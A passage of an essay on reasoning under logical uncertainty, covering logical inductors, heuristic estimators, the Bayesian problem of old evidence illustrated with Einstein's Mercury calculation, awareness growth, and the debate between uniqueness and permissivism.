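If the price stayed at 5 cents instead, a trader could buy a thousand shares for $50 and eventually collect about $100. It might have to wait a very long time for each digit, but the criterion doesn't limit the wait. If the price stayed at 20 cents, the trader would sell. This gives a reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.9, because a reasoner who kept using 0.9 over many such digits would lose an unlimited amount to a simple strategy.

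A logical inductor also comes to trust its later credences. If f(n) is some day after day n, and E_n is the value that the inductor expects on day n, then

P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n[P_f(n)(φ_n)],

where the gap between the two sides shrinks to nothing as n grows. A reasoner with credence 0.4 today who expected, on average, to have credence 0.6 next month would violate this. A trader could buy from her now and plan to sell later.

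Roughly speaking, a logical inductor also defers to its later self when the two disagree:

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) is above p) is at least about p.

The reasoner may now have credence 0.1 that a digit is 7. But if it supposes that more computation will bring its credence above 0.95, its present credence given that supposition is at least about 0.95. It treats a large future change of mind as a sign that it will have learned something.

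Garrabrant and colleagues make an exception for paradoxical sentences, such as one that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. If the price that day is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, so the inductor shouldn't defer to that price. They handle this by having the inductor's trust increase gradually around the threshold p. For a series of such sentences, one for each day, the price on the relevant day approaches 50 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can reliably predict which side it will fall on.

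### Guarantees without deadlines

All these results describe what happens eventually. Someone could replace the first million days of a logical inductor's prices with arbitrary numbers, and the sequence would still satisfy the criterion. A reasoner who today has credence 0.9 that the googolth digit of pi is 7 may therefore be a logical inductor. The theory gives a standard for learning over unlimited time, and it can't by itself show that her credence today is a bad one.

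No one can compute in advance how long she will need, either. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a deadline after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. One could then test whether a sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while also watching for a price that is below $1 by more than some margin after that margin's deadline. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1, so one of the two searches would always succeed. But no program can decide in general which sentences are theorems, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

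The reasoner's track record can mislead her as well. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list in which huge blocks of sentences each depend on whether a single remote digit is even. A sensible reasoner gives every sentence in a block of a billion a credence of 0.5, and then finds that all of them are true. She looks badly calibrated, though she made only one uncertain guess. Their basic calibration theorem is therefore conditional. For example, if the proportion of true sentences among those given a credence near 0.8 settles down, it settles near 80%.

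A logical inductor's prices reflect the consequences of what it learns only gradually, whereas Pettigrew's student crosses out every impossible row of her truth table as soon as she learns a logical fact. On day 17, for example, the inductor might have credence 0.12 in "A and B" but only 0.01 in B, because it hasn't yet learned how the two sentences are related. The usual formula for conditional probability would then make A 1,200% likely given B. Even the price of an announced theorem may not rise to $1 immediately.

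The algorithm is also far too slow to be practical. To find each day's prices, it tries one candidate set after another and checks each against every relevant combination of true and false, and a hundred unrelated sentences have about 10³⁰ combinations. It doesn't select which calculations to do, so a user can't direct it to work on one digit of pi. Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend it for practical use. They compare it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an idealized method that no computer can run but that has influenced practical methods.

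### Presuming independence

A logical inductor learns the probability of 0.1 for digits of pi from experience with other digits. A mathematician can reach it more directly, because she knows of nothing that favours one digit over another. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organization, uses the mathematician's reasoning as an example of heuristic reasoning. Her conclusion could change if someone pointed out further structure in the digits.

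In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to turn this kind of reasoning into a theory. Their central principle is that when we have estimated the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how they are related, we should multiply the estimates to get the probability of both. If we later notice a connection, we revise the result.

Twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, illustrate this. Since about one in ln N numbers near N is prime, treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. For a million, the estimate is 5,239 pairs.

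This leaves out two things. Smaller numbers are prime more often, so adding up 1/(ln x)² for every x is more accurate than using the density at a million throughout. Also, whether x is prime affects the chance that x + 2 is prime. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd as well, which doubles its chance of being prime. But a prime x above 3 leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, 3 divides x + 2. The chance that x + 2 escapes division by 3 is therefore 1/2, not the usual 2/3, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The corresponding factor is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7. Multiplying the factors for all primes gives about 1.32.

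| Argument taken into account | Estimated twin prime pairs up to a million |
|---|---|
| x and x + 2 are independent, with the density of primes at a million | 5,239 |
| Smaller numbers are prime more often | 6,247 |
| Divisibility of x affects divisibility of x + 2 | 8,248 |

The true number is 8,169, so the last estimate is about 1% too high. None of the estimates requires counting twin primes, and others can check the reason for each revision.

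The method can also fail completely. Its first step also applies to x and x + 1, where it implies that, with probability 1, infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers are both prime. In fact 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues conclude that these probabilities cover only the uncertainty due to chance, and not the possibility that the reasoner has overlooked a connection. A probability of 1 from a heuristic argument is therefore no reason to have credence 1.

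### What a good estimator would do

A proof checker accepts a proof, accepts a disproof, or gives no verdict. Christiano and colleagues want a program that always gives a best guess. They call it a heuristic estimator and write its output as

Ẽ(X, π₁, ..., π_k),

where X is the quantity in question and π₁ to π_k are the arguments supplied so far. With no arguments, it gives a default estimate.

They list six properties it should have. Its estimate for a constant should be that constant, and its estimate for a sum should be the sum of its estimates. It should respect proofs, so if someone has proved that X can't be negative, its estimate for X shouldn't be negative. Its estimates shouldn't change when it is given irrelevant arguments, or when arguments are repeated or reordered. Its estimate for a product should be the product of its estimates if none of the arguments suggest that the quantities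 are related.

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. A simple candidate takes the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that anyone has proved possible, but its estimates can be inconsistent. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, determined in a way that is too complicated to work out. The midpoint estimate for AB is 1/2, while treating A and B as independent would give 1/4. The estimates for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are also 1/2. The four estimates therefore add up to 2, but the four products must add up to 1 because exactly one of them equals 1.

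The estimator is deliberately not required to improve its estimate with every valid argument. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the estimator starts by estimating their sum as 0. It then receives a proof that A is +1 and correctly raises its estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and the error has grown from 1 to 2. A reasoner can therefore do everything right and still move away from the truth, even when nobody is choosing proofs to mislead her.

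*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If the arguments it has already considered show that its estimate is probably too low, the estimate should already be higher. A logical inductor eventually meets a similar requirement, because otherwise a trader could profit from any efficiently predictable error.

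Christiano and colleagues point out that a logical inductor wouldn't automatically raise its credence that there are infinitely many twin primes when shown the argument from independence. It would give weight to such arguments only after they had led to accurate predictions in other cases, whereas a good heuristic estimator would respond to the argument itself.

### Estimates without samples

In 2025 the center turned to the more concrete test of estimating a computation's average output at least as accurately as random sampling would with the same computing effort. ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports success on several problems with random elements, including estimating the chance that a random direction lies on the chosen side of each of several random planes and the chance that a random assignment of true and false satisfies a random logical formula.

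Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, then extended the approach to a simple kind of neural network, in which each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a fixed function to each sum. The usual way to find such a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. Wu and colleagues instead start from the known distribution of the inputs and, without running the network, calculate the approximate averages, variances and correlations in each layer from those in the previous one. They can track only averages, or also correlations among two, three or four values at a time, and they treat most of what they haven't tracked as zero. Tracking more takes longer but gives a better estimate, much as each new argument improved the count of twin primes.

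In networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 units in each layer, Wu and colleagues' best algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations for the same accuracy. Wu and colleagues also prove that for networks of fixed depth with n units and polynomial functions in each layer, the time needed for a small average error ε is at most proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof applies when ε is no larger than about 1/n.

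The advantage is greatest for rare events. Someone who draws N samples will usually see no examples of an event whose probability is 1/(100N). According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the new method sometimes estimated such a probability to within 30%, using about as many operations as the N samples would. ARC hopes eventually to detect rare but dangerous behaviour in AI systems this way. So far the method works only for networks with random weights, because training can create complicated correlations that it doesn't track. It also often takes longer to run than sampling, and it isn't the general estimator that Christiano and colleagues asked for.

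Unlike an ordinary reasoner, these estimators don't generalize from examples alone. ARC imagines a program for which a simple argument suggests an average output of 0. The estimator tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. If the inputs are 100 binary digits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, and ARC holds that the estimator should now answer 100/2¹⁰⁰, which is practically 0, because it has no argument that connects the hundred cases to the rest.

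That makes sense for a method meant to explain why the average is what it is. It would be a foolish rule for credences, since a hundred ones in a row from randomly chosen inputs are overwhelming evidence that the average isn't near 0. A person thinking about a hard question should use both kinds of reasoning. An argument from structure can give her a sensible credence before she has checked any cases, and checking cases can then reveal that the argument missed something.

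### Provisional credences

The philosopher Julia Staffel asks what standards apply to people's opinions while they are still deliberating. In *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence* (2023), she distinguishes terminal attitudes, which people form as conclusions of their reasoning, from transitional attitudes, which they form along the way. A detective halfway through a case file may have a transitional credence of 0.7 that the gardener is guilty, without having concluded anything. If she had finished the file and closed the case, the same 0.7 would be a terminal credence that she could report and act on.

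Staffel holds these attitudes to different standards. A terminal credence should reflect all the relevant evidence a person has, while a transitional one should be a reasonable response to the part of it she has worked through so far. Suppose the detective already has the whole file on her desk, and it supports a credence of only 0.2. She can rationally be at 0.7 halfway through, but only if the first half supports it. She would be at fault if she stopped there and announced 0.7 as her conclusion.

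The distinction also helps when someone gets a reason to doubt her own reasoning. Suppose the detective finishes the file, settles on a credence of 0.2, and then learns that she was too exhausted to think clearly. Staffel thinks her credence may no longer be justified as a conclusion but still be justified as a transitional attitude. She can keep 0.2 as a working opinion while she checks her reasoning.

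The person testing a 1,024-bit number for primality has a credence of about 74% after it passes five rounds. If she plans to run five more, that credence is transitional. If her computer breaks down and she has to decide at once, she must act on the same 74%. Garrabrant's reasoner has to act this way every day, trading at whatever price it has reached. Staffel's distinction therefore matters most when a person can wait. It lets her hold a provisional opinion without having to act on it, but it doesn't tell her what credence to choose when time runs out.

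## Seeing that a theory explains known facts, and thinking of new theories

On 18 November 1915, Albert Einstein told the Prussian Academy of Sciences that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, explained an old puzzle about Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun, its perihelion, shifts slightly with each orbit. The pull of the other planets accounts for more than 500 arcseconds of this shift per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but astronomers had found about 45 more, give or take 5. Einstein's equations gave 43. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) reports that he later said the result had given him heart palpitations.

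In 1915 Einstein learned a mathematical consequence of his own equations, without observing anything new. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had discovered the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit more than half a century earlier, and Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, cites a 1907 letter in which Einstein already hoped to explain it. Physicists have nevertheless treated the match as strong support for the theory, and it is hard to believe they were wrong.

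### From 18 arcseconds to 43

Einstein had tried the same calculation in 1913 with his friend Michele Besso, using an earlier version of the theory. In both versions, the extra movement per orbit is a fixed number times A / (a(1 − e²)), where A is proportional to the Sun's mass, a is half the orbit's longest diameter, and e measures how elongated the orbit is. The fixed number is 1.25π in the earlier version, which gives 18 arcseconds per century, and 3π in general relativity, which gives 43.

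Einstein kept quiet about the 18 arcseconds and kept working on the earlier theory for two years. Janssen and Renn consider this perfectly rational, because a theory that explains less than half of a discrepancy is disappointing but not refuted. Some other effect might account for the rest. Einstein and Besso checked whether the Sun's rotation could, but its effect was far too small and in the wrong direction.

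### The problem of old evidence

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that Bayesians can't explain why the calculation should have raised anyone's confidence. Let H be general relativity, E the observed movement of Mercury's perihelion, and P a physicist's credences. On the usual Bayesian account, E confirms H if P(H | E), her credence in H given E, is higher than P(H). Bayes' theorem gives

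P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

By 1915 she was certain of E, so P(E) = 1. She remains certain of E when she supposes that H is true, so P(E | H) = 1. Therefore P(H | E) = P(H), and by the same argument no known fact can confirm any theory. Even if she has a little doubt about E, so that P(E) = 0.99, conditionalizing on E can raise a credence of 0.2 to at most 0.202.

Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, separates two versions of the problem. The dynamic version is to explain why confidence in general relativity rose when Einstein did the calculation. The static version is to explain why Mercury's orbit still counts as evidence for the theory today, when physicists have long known about both. Most proposed solutions address the dynamic version.

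### Learning that the theory implies the fact

Daniel Garber proposed in 1983 that the physicist instead learns claim R, that H implies E. A logically omniscient reasoner would be certain of R from the start, so Garber treats R as a separate claim that the physicist can doubt even if it is true. He requires her to follow one elementary rule of inference: if she supposes that H is true and that H implies some claim, she must be certain of that claim too.

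Suppose she knows about Mercury but hasn't done the calculation. She thinks the theory might imply the observed figure, a different figure, or no definite figure. Her credences could be as follows.

| What the theory implies about Mercury | Theory true | Theory false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observed figure (R) | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| A different figure | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| No definite figure | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
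| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The 0 comes from Garber's rule, because a true theory can't imply a figure she knows to be wrong. When she derives the observed figure, only the top row remains, and her credence in the theory rises from 0.20 to 0.16 / 0.24, or about 0.67. R has a Bayes factor of 8, because she gave it a probability of 0.8 if the theory was true and 0.1 if it was false.

Garber proved that credences of this kind are possible, but he didn't show that a reasonable physicist would have them. Suppose she expects a true theory not to settle Mercury's orbit. Her credences might then be 0.04 and 0.20 in the top row, 0 and 0.44 in the middle row, and 0.16 and 0.16 in the bottom row. These numbers also satisfy the rule, but deriving the observed figure would lower her credence in the theory from 0.20 to 0.17.

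### What the later repairs assume

Richard Jeffrey tried to rule out such cases with an extra condition. Learning that the theory implies some definite figure, right or wrong, should not lower her credence in it. The table only just meets this condition, since her credence in the theory given that it implies a definite figure is 0.16 / 0.80 = 0.20, the same as before. A wrong figure would refute the theory, so the right one has to raise her credence.

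Sprenger objects that a precise prediction makes a theory more worth testing, but no more likely to be true. John Earman pointed out that the condition also has an odd consequence. If she thinks the theory is equally likely to give the right figure or a wrong one, deriving the right one must at least double her credence in the theory, so the condition can't hold for a theory she already considers more likely than not.

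Earman's own condition, from 1992, is weaker. It requires only that the theory be more credible if it implies the observed figure than if it implies no definite figure, as it is in the table (0.67 against 0.20). Sprenger replies that this condition is very close to what Earman wanted to prove. Jeffrey also considered assuming that the physicist is certain the theory implies some definite figure, which would remove the bottom row. Earman thought this assumption didn't fit the history, because Einstein noted that he had no proof that his solution was the only one.

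Sprenger changes whose credences are in question. He considers a scientist who understands the theory but lacks full knowledge of past observations, so that E is still uncertain for her. He then makes three assumptions:

- If H is true and implies E, then E is certain.
- If H is false, then whether it implies E makes no difference to the probability of E, which is above 0.
- If H is true but doesn't imply E, then the probability of E is less than the odds on R if H is true divided by the odds on R if H is false.

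He illustrates the middle assumption with a man who has had to cancel a skiing trip. If the man says he would have bought a winter jacket for the trip, that gives no reason to think he will or won't buy one now. The last assumption is easy to meet when R is about equally likely whether H is true or false, because the ratio is then about 1 and E only has to be somewhat uncertain.

It follows that P(H | E and R) is higher than P(H | E). Suppose the scientist gives H a credence of 0.2 and R a credence of 0.1, whether or not H is true. She gives E a probability of 0.05, unless H is true and implies it. Learning E alone would raise her credence in H to about 0.42, because the theory might turn out to imply E. Learning R as well would raise it to about 0.83. The more surprising it is that the theory implies E, the more her credence in H rises when she discovers this.

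Sprenger also proves a version of the result for derivations that are only probably correct, which is realistic because even careful scientists make mistakes. In 1913, Einstein first calculated 1,821 arcseconds for Mercury and wrote "independently checked" beside the answer, but it was a hundred times too large because he had used the wrong mass for the Sun.

But Einstein did know about Mercury, and his own confidence rose in 1915. It is also unclear what else the imagined scientist should forget. Astronomers made some later observations only because of the discrepancy, so a scientist who had never heard of it might not know about those either.

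Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, also in 2015, make no assumption about P(E) and don't require strict implication. Their physicist learns that H adequately explains E. They assume, roughly, that H is more credible in every case where it explains E than in any case where it doesn't, whether or not its closest rival also explains E. The conclusion then follows by averaging over the cases, so the result is very general but rests almost entirely on that assumption. Kinney argues in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* that both this solution and Sprenger's are either unsound or poorly motivated.

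Other philosophers give different accounts of what changed. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, suggest that a theory gains support when people become more confident that it is the only way to account for the known evidence. Fleisher, in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, uses the idea that a mind keeps its beliefs in separate fragments.

### Whether Mercury itself supports the theory

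Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, rejects the whole approach. "H implies E" is a mathematical truth, and he finds it bizarre that a mathematical truth could confirm a theory about gravity. Physicists, including Einstein, took Mercury's observed motion to be what confirmed general relativity. Howson accepts that deriving that motion from the theory raised their confidence, but he argues that what causes a belief may not support it, since a drug could also cause someone to believe the theory.

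He proposes setting aside the knowledge that E is true and asking how probable E is under each theory. E is practically certain under general relativity and extremely improbable under classical gravity. Mercury's orbit therefore gives a very large Bayes factor in favour of general relativity, regardless of when the orbit was observed.

The two accounts are easier to combine than Howson allows. He mentions that Good, the statistician who introduced dynamic probabilities, suggested treating the discovery of R as a rise in P(E | H) to 1. On this view, the physicist had already observed Mercury but didn't know how strongly the observation favoured the theory until the calculation gave her the Bayes factor.

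Even a very large Bayes factor doesn't guarantee a high credence. Howson imagines someone who tosses a fair-looking coin 100 times and then proposes a theory that the coin had to produce exactly the observed proportion of heads and that most of the moon is made of green cheese. The theory makes that proportion certain, whereas an ordinary fair coin would produce it only occasionally. But nobody should believe the theory, because its starting credence was practically 0. Explaining Mercury's orbit could raise credence in general relativity because physicists already had some reason to take the theory seriously.

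Howson's comparison also leaves out some rival explanations. Le Verrier had suggested that an undiscovered planet was pulling on Mercury, which would have explained the discrepancy without changing the law of gravity. The more credence a physicist gave to unseen matter near the Sun, the less Mercury's orbit favoured Einstein's theory.

A match is also weaker evidence if a false theory could easily have produced it. In the table, a false theory had a 10% chance of implying the observed figure, so deriving it could not have multiplied the odds by more than 10. If the theorist built the theory to give that figure, the chance was 100%, and deriving it doesn't change the odds. *Problem of Old Evidence*, an entry on the AI alignment research website Alignment Forum, discusses a fictional Dr. Bad whose theory is rigged to fit Mercury's orbit. One response is that Einstein's theory is too mathematically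 succinct for that kind of adjustment to be hidden in it.

Mercury had some influence on Einstein's choice of theory, because he gave the 18 arcseconds as one of his reasons for abandoning the earlier version. But general relativity has no number he could have adjusted to turn 18 into 43.

### A possibility nobody had considered

The physicist in the table had a credence in general relativity before she did the calculation, but other physicists had no credence in the theory until Einstein produced it. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, think Bayesians should solve this problem first, since old evidence can't raise a credence that doesn't exist.

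Conditionalization can't give you a credence in a theory you've just thought of, because it never adds possibilities. Giving every unconsidered theory a credence of 0 doesn't help, because multiplying 0 by any scaling factor still gives 0.

Wenmackers and Romeijn describe a food inspector who wants to know whether a restaurant takes the required precautions against salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen is careful and a 20% chance if it is careless. She orders five dishes and tests each with a strip that she trusts completely. All five test positive.

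The probability of five positives is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for a careless one. The Bayes factor is therefore 3.2 million in favour of carelessness. If she began with even odds, she is now 99.99997% confident that the kitchen is careless. Then it occurs to her that the strips may be contaminated, in which case they would all be positive whatever she ordered.

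To work out what to believe, she can ask what credence she would have given contaminated strips before the meal, had she thought of them. She then divides her remaining credence equally between the careful and careless kitchens, and conditionalizes on the five positive results.

| Starting credence in contaminated strips | Credence in contaminated strips after five positives | Credence in a careless kitchen after five positives |
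|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 86.2% | 13.8% |
| 0.01% | 38.5% | 61.5% |
| 0.001% | 5.9% | 94.1% |

If contaminated strips deserved even a 1% starting credence, her credence about the kitchen falls from near-certainty to 1.6%, although she has tested nothing further. A new explanation, however well it fits, can gain this much only if the old ones predicted the results badly. Under the two old explanations, the average probability of five positives was only 0.00016, so the odds of the new one are multiplied by 6,250. If that average had been 0.5, the odds could at most have doubled, and a 1% starting credence would have become about 2%.

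Her earlier confidence is no protection. The 99.99997% meant only that carelessness explained the results far better than carefulness did.

### What should stay the same

Bayesians generally try to leave alone any credence that a change gives them no reason to revise. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, ask whether this principle extends to ideas a person had never considered. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 that would extend it, which they called reverse Bayesianism. For any two claims A and B that she had already considered,

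P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B).

The inspector follows this rule in every row of the table. A careless kitchen remains 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one, because contaminated strips would give no information about the kitchen. The rule doesn't determine how much credence the new possibility should get.

To make room for new theories, Wenmackers and Romeijn add a catch-all hypothesis, which is true if all the explicit hypotheses are false. When someone thinks of a new theory, they split the catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all, keeping the ratios among the old hypotheses fixed. The catch-all implies nothing definite about what anyone should observe, so Wenmackers and Romeijn represent its probabilities by a range of values. Earman worried that if each new theory takes its starting credence from what remains of the catch-all, later theories will start with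 less and less credence. Wenmackers and Romeijn argue that leaving the catch-all's probabilities open avoids this.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) generalizes the original model so that discovering a new possible consequence can also rule out some situations the person had thought possible.

In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Anna Mahtani raises a more basic problem for the general form of the rule. Such a problem can arise when a man hears a noise in his attic. Suppose he thinks that either his cat or a squirrel is making it, and gives each a credence of 1/2. He therefore also has credence 1/2 that a wild animal is making it. Then he thinks of bats. If he keeps the ratio of cat to squirrel at 1 to 1, and the ratio of cat to wild animal at 1 to 1, then "squirrel" and "wild animal" must still have the same probability, which leaves no probability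 for bats.

He could apply the rule only to the specific animals, which might give the cat, squirrel and bats 1/3 each. Or he could apply it to "cat" and "wild animal", which might leave the cat at 1/2 and give the squirrel and bats 1/4 each. The choice depends on why he suspected a wild animal. If he had heard scratching that could have come from many creatures, the probability he gives to bats should come out of the squirrel's. If he had thought specifically of a squirrel he'd seen on the roof, bats are a further possibility. Mahtani argues that no plausible restriction of the rule always gives the right answer, and that the attitudes a person was already disposed to have towards ideas she hadn't considered matter.

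The inspector can run into the same difficulty. Suppose she wonders whether a supplier delivered heavily infected meat. She gives this a 10% chance, and thinks such meat would infect half the dishes from a careful kitchen and 90% from a careless one. Five positive results would favour a careless kitchen by only about 19 to 1, and her credence that the kitchen is careful would rise from 0.00003% to about 5%. This breaks the rule if "careful" has its ordinary meaning, but not if it meant a kitchen where each dish has a 1% chance of infection, since that hypothesis is still 3.2 million times less probable than its careless counterpart.

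Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, therefore separates the task into two stages. A person first works out how her old possibilities fit into the enlarged set, then assigns credences to the possibilities in that set. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, instead defends orthodox Bayesianism, arguing that thinking of something new always means drawing finer distinctions within possibilities one already had. On this view, the inspector had implicitly allowed for contaminated strips under "something else", and she can now distinguish that possibility from the rest.

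Both approaches still need a starting credence for the new idea, and the inspector must choose it already knowing the results the idea is meant to explain. Records of how often strips are faulty would help. Without them, she can too easily give too much credence to an explanation made to fit the results. Five tests have 32 possible patterns of positive and negative results, and for each pattern someone could propose that the strips were bound to produce it. Contamination is a better explanation than most of these because there is an ordinary way for it to make every strip positive.

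*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method can fail to bring a reasoner's credences into line with the true hypothesis, even with unlimited data. It also offers a version that guarantees a form of this convergence. The original method can fail when there is an endless supply of false hypotheses that each fit the data so far. Giving a new hypothesis no credit for results known before anyone proposed it prevents this. The inspector would then have to keep her starting credence that the strips are contaminated until she had tried one on something she knew to be clean.

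## Judging the same evidence differently

Ruth wonders whether it is wrong to kill a healthy, well-treated sheep for meat when she could eat something else. The sheep would lose several good years of life. But it makes no plans for those years, and nobody would have bred it if people didn't eat lamb. On Monday she has credence 0.3 that the killing is wrong. She thinks about it on and off all week, and by Friday her credence is 0.7. She has learned nothing new about sheep and has known the usual arguments since she was a student, but the lost years now seem to matter more.

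Many large changes in moral, political and philosophical belief are like Ruth's. She has changed how much weight she gives to considerations she already had. She has no result she could check on another machine, as someone testing a number for primality does, and she hasn't thought of a new hypothesis, as the food inspector did. Yet her odds have gone up by a factor of about 5.4, almost as much as seeing a light in a friend's window would raise her odds that he was home.

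### One rational answer or several

Whether Ruth's change was rational depends partly on how many rational attitudes her evidence allows. Uniqueness is the thesis that a given body of evidence allows only one rational attitude to any claim. Permissivism is the thesis that it sometimes allows more than one. Suppose Ruth's brother Tom has the same evidence and has had credence 0.7 for years. At most one of them was rational on Monday if uniqueness is true, but both may have been if permissivism is true.

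Everyday experience favours permissivism. *Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) discusses Gideon Rosen's example of palaeontologists who study the same facts and disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. It is hard to believe that every camp but one is irrational. A defender of uniqueness could say that their evidence differs slightly, because no two people have lived the same life. Schoenfield replies that if such differences counted, we could no longer say that a palaeontologist has more relevant evidence than a philosopher who has visited more grocery stores in Ohio.

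Her stronger argument is that nothing seems able to single out one answer. General principles of reasoning, such as preferring the best explanation, don't determine whether someone must see 28 black ravens or 29 before believing that all ravens are black. They also don't determine exactly how a sheep's lost years compare with its lack of plans. A defender of uniqueness has to accept a great many precise facts of this kind without explanation.

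The philosopher Roger White, the best-known defender of uniqueness, argues that one body of evidence can't support both a claim and its negation, because whatever supports a claim counts equally against its negation. Schoenfield answers that evidence supports a claim only relative to a person's epistemic standards, meaning her way of forming opinions from evidence, which she expects to lead her to the truth. Ruth and Tom may have different but reasonable standards, and the evidence doesn't support both answers under either set.

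Schultheis (2018), in *Belief and Evidence*, raises a problem about the edges of a permitted range. Suppose Ruth's evidence permits any credence from 0.3 to 0.7, but she can't tell exactly where the range begins. For all she knows, the lowest permitted credence is 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. In the first two cases, 0.3 and 0.4 are both permitted, but in the third, 0.3 is not. A credence of 0.4 is therefore sometimes safer than 0.3 and never riskier. Schultheis holds that choosing the riskier credence is irrational, so 0.3 isn't permitted after all. The same reasoning rules out the credence at the edge of any other range.

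Believers in uniqueness don't have this problem. If Ruth thought that only one credence was rational and wasn't sure which, she would have no safe alternative to prefer. Permissivists who think that what is rational for a person depends on her standards may avoid the problem in the same way, because even if a credence of 0.5 is rational for somebody, Ruth can't be sure that her own standards recommend it.

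A large change of mind is easier to justify if uniqueness is true. In that case at least one of Ruth's two credences, 0.3 and 0.7, was irrational, so she may have spent the week correcting a mistake. If both were permitted, she had no mistake to correct, and it is harder to say why she should have changed her credence.

### Switching at will

If both credences are permitted, Ruth could apparently switch between them whenever she liked, perhaps because her new friends are vegetarians. White imagines someone who can either examine the evidence or take a randomly chosen pill that will give her one of the permitted beliefs. Either way, she will end up with a rational belief, so a permissivist seems to have no reason to prefer examining the evidence. Ye (2019) raises a similar problem for people who keep their credence. Since Ruth can't say that hers is more rational than the alternative, she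 can only say that she is used to it or that it helps her sleep, which are poor reasons to believe anything.

Schoenfield replies that Ruth does have a reason to refuse the pill. If it changes her credence but not her standards, it may leave her with an opinion that is less likely to be accurate by her own standards. If it changes her standards too, she will be satisfied afterwards, but she doesn't now expect the new standards to be as reliable a guide to the truth as her present ones. She can regard Tom's standards as equally rational and still think hers are more reliable.

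People often worry when they learn that they would have had different moral or religious beliefs if they had grown up elsewhere. Schoenfield also argues that they needn't become much less confident for that reason if the evidence permits either belief, because their upbringing hasn't given them an irrational belief.

In *Dynamic Permissivism*, Podgorski finds this too reassuring. Suppose Ruth discovers that a scientist instilled her standards in childhood after tossing a coin to choose between two sets that lead to opposite conclusions about killing animals. Her conclusion looks good by the standards she was given, but this should hardly reassure her. Schoenfield accepts that nobody can justify their most basic standards without relying on them, and adds that this is equally true for believers in uniqueness.

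*Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection* (2016) also rejects Schoenfield's reply, though it keeps her strategy of appealing to standards. Dandelet (2023), in *Arbitrary switching and concern for truth*, doesn't appeal to standards. She argues that caring about the truth partly consists in ignoring the benefits of holding a belief, and in approving of ignoring them. On her account, if Ruth cares about the truth, she doesn't count her friends' approval as a reason to switch beliefs, so she can refuse to switch for their sake without first comparing two routes to the truth.

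Schoenfield's reply also makes Ruth's actual change harder to defend. If her standards changed during the week, on Monday she would have expected the change to make her less accurate, just as she would with the pill. She could have approved of it in advance only if she was going to apply the same standards more carefully. But when someone comes to feel that a sheep's lost years matter more, often even she can't tell whether her standards have changed or she is applying her old ones more carefully.

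Podgorski's own version of permissivism avoids this difficulty by setting rules for the process of considering a question. When someone forms or reaffirms a belief by considering a question, the evidence she takes into account must support that belief. But people have limited time, so they needn't reopen a question whenever they learn something relevant, or review everything they know when they do reopen it. Suppose one person receives a large body of evidence against a belief all at once, and another receives the same evidence in tiny monthly pieces over twenty years. The first ought to reconsider, but the second may never receive a piece big enough to make reconsidering worthwhile. They would then have the same evidence but different beliefs, and neither would have been irrational.

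On this view the evidence can support only one answer, so Ruth can't choose between 0.3 and 0.7. She can still decide whether to spend Saturday thinking about sheep or playing tennis. If on Monday she had considered only the most obvious points, and by Friday she had gone through much more of what she knows, both credences may have been rational, and she has no reason to go back to the first. Podgorski writes about belief and disbelief, but the idea seems to extend to credences.

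His account is less helpful if Ruth went through the same considerations on both days and only weighed them differently. He notes that it leaves limited room for permissible disagreement among professional philosophers, whose job is to consider such questions thoroughly. That is a drawback, because permissivism seems well suited to explaining such disputes. *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* points out that without permissivism, a philosopher has to say that she, her opponents or both have misjudged their shared evidence, though her opponents often seem just as smart and hard-working as she is.

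### Whether Monday matters on Friday

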